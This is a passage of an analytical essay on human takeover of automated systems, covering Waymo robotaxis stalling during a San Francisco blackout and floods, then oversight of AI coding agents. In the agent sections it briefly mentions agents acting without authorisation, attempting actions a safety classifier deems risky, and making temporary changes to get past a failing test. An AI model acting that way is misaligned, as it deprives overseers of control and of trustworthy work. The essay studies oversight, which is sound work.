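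The line between advice and driving is less clear than Waymo's terminology suggests. Waymo's creeping tool lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car from a traffic lane to the shoulder of a fast road, using fixed steering angles. Waymo wrote in February 2026 that it had never used the tool outside training.

### The evening of 20 December

The power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and, at one point, 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases a car also requested confirmation from an agent before going, and waited at the junction for the answer.

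Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its passenger service, this sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | First signals go dark; the cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Requests far exceed the usual number, answers slow down, and cars wait at dark junctions |
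| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall its cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still off |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that, under the commission's definition, they could not end without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at most 63, staff or first responders had to retrieve the car. Waymo cautioned that the total also includes stops for ordinary reasons such as congestion.

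Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Most crossings therefore worked, but one badly placed car can block a street. Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (2025) reported in *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* that at least one city official said stalled cars had impeded emergency vehicles. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved by hand.

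City officials also had trouble reaching Waymo and got through only after the mayor called personally. Waymo had staff to answer requests from its cars, but the city had no easy way to tell the company which car to move first.

Waymo did not explain why the surge came only after five fairly quiet hours. The sun set just before 5 p.m. that day, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the cars to interpret, and evening traffic may have added to the difficulty.

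### A backlog or a lost connection

Waymo attributes the stops to a backlog of requests, and its representatives told a hearing at San Francisco City Hall on 2 March 2026 that the system had been overwhelmed. But CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the mobile network failed with the power and the cars lost contact with their base. According to CBS, most of them pulled over and parked, while 63 stopped in intersections to wait for instructions. The difference matters because hiring more agents would not help a car that has no signal.

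A backlog of requests explains most of the evidence better than lost connections do. Agents received an unusual number of requests, which cars without a connection could not have sent. Waymo could hardly have recalled its fleet that evening if most cars had been out of reach. Waymo also told Markey that a car without contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. If that worked, cars with no signal should have left the junctions, and those that stayed would have been waiting for an answer.

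But a poor connection may have made the backlog worse by slowing each exchange. Mobile masts often switch to batteries in a power cut and fail hours later, which would fit the delay until evening. Waymo's filing doesn't mention the network, and the company has an interest in attributing the backlog to a cause that it has already fixed.

People retrieved at most 63 cars, which is also the number of cars in intersections. If these were the same cars, slow responses from remote assistance don't fully explain why they were stuck, because a response would eventually have released them. They may not be the same cars, since Waymo's count of retrievals includes cars parked out of the way.

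Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, raised two further possibilities in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* soon after the blackout. The cars may have rejected the agents' advice, or the company may have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Records of when each car had a signal, when it requested help and what it did with the response would distinguish between these explanations, but Waymo has published only totals.

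### How the queue grows

Waymo has not published its request rates either, so the following calculation uses invented ones. Suppose that 2,500 cars each ask one question an hour and that an agent spends 30 seconds on each. The number of agents busy at any moment is then, on average,

2,500 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ 21.

The 70 agents on duty normally have plenty of spare capacity. Suppose a power cut makes 800 of the cars each send a help request every five minutes.

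| | Normal hour | Power cut |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from unaffected cars | 2,500 | 1,700 |
| Questions from the 800 affected cars | none | 9,600 |
| Agents needed | 21 | 94 |
| Questions that 70 agents can answer | 8,400 | 8,400 |

The cars now ask 11,300 questions an hour, so the backlog at first grows by 2,900 an hour. It does not grow at that rate for long, because a car that is waiting for an answer doesn't ask another question. After about a quarter of an hour, the queue settles. The agents then have 6,700 answers an hour left for the 800 affected cars, so each car gets one every 430 seconds instead of every 300. It spends the extra 130 seconds waiting, and at any moment about

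800 × 130 / 430 ≈ 240

cars are standing still. A shortage of a quarter of the agents needed has made every question into a stop of more than two minutes, long enough to count in the commission's statistics.

The wait also depends heavily on how many agents are available. With only 50 of the 70, it would rise from about two minutes to six. This could easily happen, because agents are allowed to answer only the kinds of question they are certified for, and some may be busy with a crash. Stopped cars can also create new questions. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others, and a blocked car may send agents a question about how to get around.

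If each confirmation took 30 seconds, one for each of the 7,000 successful crossings at dark signals would have taken 58 hours of work. Spread evenly from noon to 11 at night, that would have occupied only about five agents. The agents must have fallen behind because requests came close together, took much longer to answer, or greatly outnumbered the successful crossings.

### Why staffing for the average fails

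The fan-out formula for ships and drones also starts from average demand. Averages are a good guide to staffing when cars need help for unrelated reasons, such as a delivery van on one street and a fallen branch on another. If 21 agents were busy on average, the number would usually vary by about five in either direction by chance, and unrelated problems would almost never occupy all 70.

A power cut makes the requests depend on each other, because when one car meets a dark signal, the next is much more likely to meet one too. The 70 agents are more than three times the average need, but that margin protects only against requests that coincide by chance.

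A bigger fleet can make this harder to notice. If the fleet were ten times as large, about 208 agents would be busy on average, and the number would usually vary by only about 14 by chance, or 7 per cent instead of 22. A manager could then keep fewer spare agents per car and still answer promptly on every normal day. Waymo also expects its cars to ask fewer questions per mile as they improve and intends to adjust its staffing accordingly, so there could be fewer agents per car in a future surge.

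Keeping 94 agents on duty would have covered the hypothetical power cut, but 73 of them would have had nothing to do on a normal day, and a larger outage would still have overwhelmed them. It makes more sense to reduce the number of questions and decide which to answer first than to add agents. Smith pointed out that freeing one particular car may release several behind it, which a system that treats each car separately would miss.

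### When stopping is the wrong fallback

Waymo classes its system as level 4, so its cars must reach a minimal risk condition without human help. A ship waiting for an answer in mid-ocean is usually already in such a condition, but a taxi waiting at a junction where the traffic lights are out may block a fire engine even if its passenger is safe. The car requests help because its system is uncertain how to proceed through the junction, so it is likely to wait where it does the most harm.

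Smith has argued for years that the SAE definition should set a minimum standard for where and how a car stops. If a car pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 would arguably be the more accurate classification. The system would still depend on a person to get it out of trouble, although that person is not in the car.

Stopping may be the right choice for each car that can't determine how to proceed, but two hundred stopped cars can gridlock a district. Philip Koopman, an American specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, called the blackout a warning shot and said an earthquake would have been a real problem. In an earthquake, power and phone networks could fail together, the streets would be full of new obstacles, and many more emergency vehicles would need to get through.

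Waymo's cars waited at the dark signals for an answer. With a better fallback, a car that got no answer within, say, 30 seconds would cross with extra caution or pull over to the nearest kerb. Neither option is always available in heavy traffic, but with a time limit, the designer would have to decide in advance what the car should do without an answer.

### Fewer questions, then floods

By the end of January 2026, Waymo had set up alerts for staff when requests about dark signals surge. On the day of the blackout, it suspended service 55 minutes after the surge began, so an earlier warning could help a good deal. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. It had introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

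These changes address the cause that Waymo identified, but the confirmations were meant to catch the occasional junction that a car had misjudged. Removing them loses little if agents almost never told a car not to go, but Waymo has not published how often they did. If it was once in every hundred cases, the cars now have to get those junctions right without help.

Waymo's cars blocked streets in San Francisco again on 18 November 2026, this time because of floods. The mayor said at least five got stuck (Infobae, 2026, *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados*). One stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Waymo suspended service at around 11 that morning.

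The cause was probably different. In April an empty Waymo car had driven into floodwater in San Antonio and been swept into a creek. The company then recalled nearly 3,800 cars, as reported in AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A software update did not stop another car from driving into a flooded street in Atlanta, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). In San Francisco, cars stopped at the water instead. That is much better than driving in, but they blocked the few lanes that other drivers could still use.

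The reports of the flood do not describe a backlog of requests. A passenger whose car stopped at a flooded intersection told the San Francisco Chronicle that operators got it into the right-hand lane after half an hour of failed attempts. Her account suggests that somebody was working on her car for much of that time and that a shorter queue would not have freed it. The operators may have moved the car themselves, which would go beyond the advice Waymo describes, or they may only have suggested a path that the car finally accepted.

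Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at four in the morning on 23 November, before the next storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars off the road removes the need for any takeover, which is a sensible response to a forecast storm, but nobody forecast the blackout.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

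NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the agent answered. There was no crash.

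In this case the takeover turned a correct action into a wrong one. The NTSB's account includes the question and the answer but does not describe the images on the agent's screen. The agent may have had a poor view of the lights, or may have seen other drivers passing the bus and inferred that it was not loading.

Markey's office raised two other explanations, that the agent lacked a US driving licence or received outdated images, but neither seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and Waymo's agents without US licences work abroad. The usual delay from a US centre is only 150 milliseconds, and the stop arms were out the whole time.

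The car's ability to reject advice did not help either. A car can reject a physically dangerous suggestion, such as a path that leads into a cyclist, because its sensors detect the cyclist. But when it requests help because its sensors and software cannot determine what something means, it has much less basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

Removing the agent would not have made the cars safe around school buses, however. Waymo had recalled the software of 3,067 cars a month earlier because they were passing stopped buses, and Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, judged that the recall had not fully solved the problem. Federal regulators opened a further inquiry into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

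### What an agent can know in a few seconds

Remote agents are out of the loop by design, so they have to build situation awareness from scratch with each request. The ships' captains wanted about three minutes to do this in an emergency, but a Waymo agent is supposed to answer within seconds.

Waymo makes this possible by asking narrow questions. An agent who only has to say whether a bus has its signals on doesn't need to understand the whole street scene. The car also stays in control while it waits for an answer, so the agent doesn't have to prevent a collision or steer without feeling how the car handles.

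But a narrow question directs the agent's attention to one detail, which is set by the car's software. The agent in Michigan could have been looking for lights and missed the stop arms, or judged from a single view without seeing the children. A better prompt might include the last ten seconds of video and the question "Could children be crossing?" Agents would take longer to answer it, so Waymo would need more agents or cars would wait longer. With the invented rates above, going from 30 to 60 seconds a question would raise the number of agents needed in the power cut from 94 to 188.

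Zoox, another robotaxi company, gives its operators more context. Their screens show what the car detects and what it is about to do, and they can hear the sound it picks up. This should help them notice when a car has interpreted its surroundings incorrectly, but Zoox has not published error rates with and without these displays. Markey's office compared licences and signal delays because the companies disclosed them, but neither measures how often agents answer correctly.

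Waymo measures its agents' correctness and handling time, and it withdraws an agent's certificate immediately after a mistake. Close supervision may reduce errors, but judging people on speed can push them to answer before they understand the scene, particularly when the queue is long.

### Whether fewer people would make the cars safer

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued instead that less human involvement would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over during the blackout without mobile service, and that regulators had set them up to fail by requiring a connection.

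The blackout partly supports him. The cars handled thousands of dark signals, but some blocked junctions while waiting for an answer to a question meant as an extra precaution. However, a rule requiring a connection doesn't require a car to wait in a junction for an answer. Waymo chose that behaviour and could change it and keep the connection, which the company also needs to recall its cars and speak to passengers.

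Waymo's crash record is the strongest argument for letting the cars decide more. The company told Markey that its cars, over their first 127 million driverless miles (204 million kilometres), had 90 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. A Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found that the vast majority of incidents involving Waymo vehicles caused no injuries.

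The 90 per cent figure is Waymo's own calculation, and it depends on comparing the cars with human drivers on similar roads at similar times. We can infer little from it about deaths alone, because deaths are rare over 127 million miles. Americans drive roughly 3.3 trillion miles a year and about 40,000 people die on the roads, which works out to about 1.5 deaths per 127 million miles on average. A count of crashes also leaves out the harm done when a car delays an ambulance.

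More importantly for Riggs's argument, Waymo achieved this record with agents available to answer questions, so it can't show how safe the cars would be alone. To find out, Waymo could have its software record its own decision before each answer arrives, then check later whether the software or the agent was right. The company may already do this, but it has not published a comparison.

### Rules for remote operators

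The United States has no general federal standard for remote assistance. Zoox must meet training and reporting requirements for its operators, but only as a condition of an exemption that lets it operate its unusual vehicles. The industry has had a voluntary code of practice since 2023, and Waymo had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its programme against that code in 2025. Senator Edward J. Markey has called on the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate and is working on a bill that would impose strict limits on remote operators, according to his office.

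California goes further. Its Department of Motor Vehicles has training requirements for remote operators, which Zoox told Markey it follows. The state's utilities commission collects data on stops of two minutes or more. Waymo normally treats its figures as confidential but made an exception for the blackout. From 2028 the state will fine robotaxi companies whose cars obstruct emergency vehicles, according to TuttoTech's *Waymo sospende i robotaxi a San Francisco dopo numerosi blocchi* (2026). In November 2026 the Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents involving emergency vehicles and construction sites.

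The commission has also asked whether it should set a maximum time for support staff to reach a passenger. Waymo opposed any such standard, arguing that staffing and response times will vary as fleets grow and the cars learn to solve more problems without help. This is a fair objection to requiring a fixed number of agents per car, which would soon be out of date, but a weaker one to limiting waiting times, because a company could meet the limit either by reducing requests for help or by adding agents.

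None of these rules covers a surge of requests like the one on 20 December. Trained agents, licensed in the right country and working with a fast connection, would still have faced more questions than they could answer. Koopman and Missy Cummings, who had measured the same kind of waiting in her drone experiments, both proposed requiring additional permits for robotaxi fleets above a certain size, to make sure that companies can cope with large-scale failures. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed agents, lost communications and blocked roads, and that involve local officials.

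A permit of this kind would need a practical test. A regulator could require a company to simulate a power cut across a third of a city, first with the usual number of agents and then with no connection. The company would have to show how many cars would still be stopped in traffic lanes after ten minutes. It could pass with more staff, better triage, or cars that clear the road by themselves, so the regulator would not need to set a ratio of agents to cars.

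## AI agents that hand work back to their users

Unlike Waymo's agents, who are people, an AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run code, edit files or send messages. A user describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent works for minutes or hours until it finishes, fails or stops to request a decision. It can hand back an entire unfinished task, whereas a Waymo car sends a person one narrow question and keeps control while it waits.

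Suppose a developer tells an agent to change how a shop's website takes payments, and the agent stops after an hour because a test keeps failing. She has a log of several hundred actions, 30 changed files and a half-finished plan she did not make. She has to work out which changes belong to the plan and which were temporary attempts to get past the failing test.

A developer taking over work from an AI agent may have hours to understand it, because the files don't change while she reads them. A driver taking over from an automated car has only seconds, but can see most of what matters by looking up through the windscreen. The developer has to reconstruct a series of decisions, and the files may not show the reasons for them.

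### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In a typical turn, the agent works for about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

New users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns rather than 5. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for moments when they need to step in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses that these users grant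 much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The data don't show which reading is better, because nobody counted the errors that users should have stopped but didn't.

In most of these takeovers, the user makes a decision and the agent keeps doing the work. When Claude Code stopped by itself, it was most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent). Users who interrupted most often did so to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), and only 7 per cent did so to carry out the next step themselves. The agent stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude itself classified the reasons, and Anthropic accepts that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

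### What people catch when an agent asks permission

A permission prompt is a small takeover request, because the agent waits while a person decides whether it may run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how well people make this decision. The company paid 1,053 testers to work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

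Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Complacency would explain the decline, because nearly every earlier prompt had been harmless.

An automatic classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it let through. If these testers are typical, asking a person to approve whatever the classifier allows would raise the detection rate only from 89 to 89.6 per cent.

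Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and the testers risked nothing of their own in the test environment. People may check more carefully when a command could delete their own files. In real use, users approve 97 per cent of prompts, but most prompts are probably safe, so that figure alone does not show carelessness.

Claude Code may also return to manual approval after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The user, who has not judged any commands for a long time, then has to judge those of an agent that has repeatedly attempted actions the classifier considers risky. A user who has seen few prompts may examine them more closely, but even early in their sessions, the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

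### Whether people understand work they delegated

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half used an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so these students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, the students answered questions about their own code without seeing it, and then added new features with only the chatbot to help.

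The agent users finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they understood their code much less well, even though the agent summarised its work and showed each edit for review. The gap in understanding was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call large. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 explanation fits this result, since the students who had to write the code also made the choices in it.

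Adding features without the agent resembles taking back control, and the agent users did slightly better at it than the chatbot users. They started from better code, which roughly made up for knowing it less well. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, the chatbot users did better. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the agent had influenced how accurate the first versions were.

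Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested how well people find errors in code. Each of the 35 participants, who ranged from students to professional developers, wrote one short piece of code by hand and another with an AI chat tool. The researchers then planted errors in both pieces and in a third that the participant had never seen.

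| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent looking |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

Participants said they remembered the original code for 59 per cent of the errors they found in handwritten code, but for only 34 per cent of those they found in AI-assisted code. Yet AI saved them about ten minutes of writing, and they spent only half a minute longer looking for errors. On tasks this small, delegating saves time even if a person later has to repair the code. It might not in a large system, where more of the work is understanding how the parts fit together. Participants also worked with the tool step by step, so they saw more of the code being made than someone who leaves an agent running for an hour.

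Studies of how AI affects learning have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment in which software engineers who learned a new library with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz. In another, access to an assistant raised scores on unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations. In both, people who asked AI for explanations did better than those who had it do the work.

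### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have stopped an agent partway through a long task and measured how well its user took over. Both coding studies used short tasks, and their participants started from finished code. Anthropic's testers judged single commands.

The claim that takeover gets harder as agents work longer therefore rests largely on analogy. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, Friedrichsen applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise agents and concludes that they can supervise properly only if they keep doing the work themselves. He is a software practitioner reasoning from her paper and his own experience, and he says the loss of skill he expects is not yet visible.

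A direct test would be fairly simple. Some developers would work on a task by hand for two hours while others supervised an agent. Researchers would then give everyone the same half-finished project with a hidden fault, and measure how long they took to find it and whether they fixed it correctly. Varying how long the agent worked alone would show whether longer autonomy makes taking over harder.

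### One person, several agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company uses agents in its own research. By mid-August 2026, its agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked, and a growing number of researchers had four or more running at once.

The agents still needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An automatic classifier made these judgements, counting anything from a hint to a rescue as an intervention. The figure excludes tasks that failed despite an intervention.

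A researcher with four agents is in effect running a small control centre. The fan-out formula implies that one person could supervise five agents if each works alone for 40 minutes and then needs ten minutes of attention. The number falls to three if the person needs another ten minutes each time to remember what the agent was doing.

Switching between unrelated tasks is probably at least as hard for a supervisor of agents as switching between ships is for an operator with six of them, because the ships have identical dashboards. Requests can also arrive together, for instance when a service that all the agents use breaks down. Waiting matters less than it did in San Francisco, since a stopped agent usually blocks only its own task. An agent that makes a mistake without stopping is a bigger problem, because it keeps building on the mistake. In Cummings and Mitchell's drone experiment, unnoticed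 problems caused the longest delays, and the same may well be true of agents. But this is inferred from other machines and needs testing on people who supervise AI agents.

### When the reviewer is the one who takes over

At most software companies, a developer submits each change as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the product. If an agent wrote the change, the reviewer may be the first person to examine it closely.

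*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI. Output per developer nearly doubled within ten months. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
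|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People did more real reviewing than before, but far too little to keep up with the growth in pull requests. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310. Those with a written human comment rose from about 39 to 65, while those without one rose from about 61 to 245.

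The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. Automated review may be catching much of what people used to catch. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues note that their measures miss many defects and incidents.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), Newman, Bird and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 people there. In the survey, 56 per cent said keeping up with reviews had become harder, and 22 per cent said it had become easier. Forty-nine per cent said developers were unable to explain their own code changes more often than before AI, while 26 per cent said this happened less often. These are opinions, and people who struggle with reviews may have been more willing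 to answer.

If they are right, reviewers are losing a source of help that other people who take over can use: a person who can explain the situation. Most of the ships' captains found the duty officer's explanation effective when they came to the bridge in a crisis. When a reviewer asks why a change was made, the author may have no idea. The reviewer can ask the agent instead, but its explanation may leave out the assumption that caused the fault.

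Respondents who used AI to review code reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, although most respondents thought it had made their reviews faster and better. Newman and colleagues suggest that overloaded reviewers may be more likely to use it. Respondents gave high ratings to having the code's author do more of the checks before submission. This would also make it easier to take over the work, because the author would have to understand the change while its purpose was still fresh.

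### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises the article as requiring that overseers know what the system can and cannot do, can detect problems, avoid relying on it too much, and can stop or change its operation. The oversight measures must match the risk and the setting. Most coding agents fall outside the article, but an agent that screens job applicants could be covered.

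These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Critics object that the article assumes a person can notice a problem and act in time. Saghafian and colleagues argue that intervening gets harder as automation increases, while the overseer remains responsible for the outcome. They say an overseer needs both to understand what the system is doing and to have the power to intervene. Anthropic's testers had that power because they could refuse any command, but about six in seven still approved the dangerous one.

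The objection is strongest if a provider can comply by adding a stop button and naming someone to press it. But the article's duty applies to how the system is designed, so a regulator could reasonably treat a low detection rate as a fault in the system instead of blaming the overseer. For that to work, providers would have to test overseers by planting errors once the system has run normally for hours, and report how many the overseers caught.

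### Pausing and undoing

Unlike an aircraft in flight, an agent can stop. Developers also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can discard an agent's changes and start again. This works well when the agent edits a private copy of a project, because the user can throw away a failed attempt without understanding it.

Keeping the useful part of the agent's attempt is harder, because the user has to work out which changes depend on which. Stopping the agent at the wrong moment can also cause problems, such as leaving a database with only half its records converted to a new format. Pausing the agent helps only if somebody knows a pause is needed. In 2026 some AI developers learned of their agents' unauthorised actions only days or weeks later, so they could not take over in time.

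Some actions cannot be undone. Nobody can recall an email that a customer has read or make a leaked password secret again. Deleted data is gone if there is no backup, and a payment may come back only if the recipient agrees.

Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of the actions its models took for business customers and other developers were irreversible. That is a small share of actions, but agents take many. If every action carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one irreversible action in 100 would be

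1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 55 per cent.

Irreversible actions are concentrated in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers' emails takes them constantly, while one that tidies code may never take any. An irreversible action is not necessarily harmful, since most sent emails are fine.

This suggests letting agents work freely on anything that can be restored, and requiring a person's approval for anything else. Prompts would then be rare enough to deserve attention, but the people answering them would still need to know what the agent had been doing. Having them approve a plan at the start could help. Anthropic found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of permission prompts. A rejection may reflect the user's taste more than any danger they noticed, but it does show that they read the plan and made a choice about the work.
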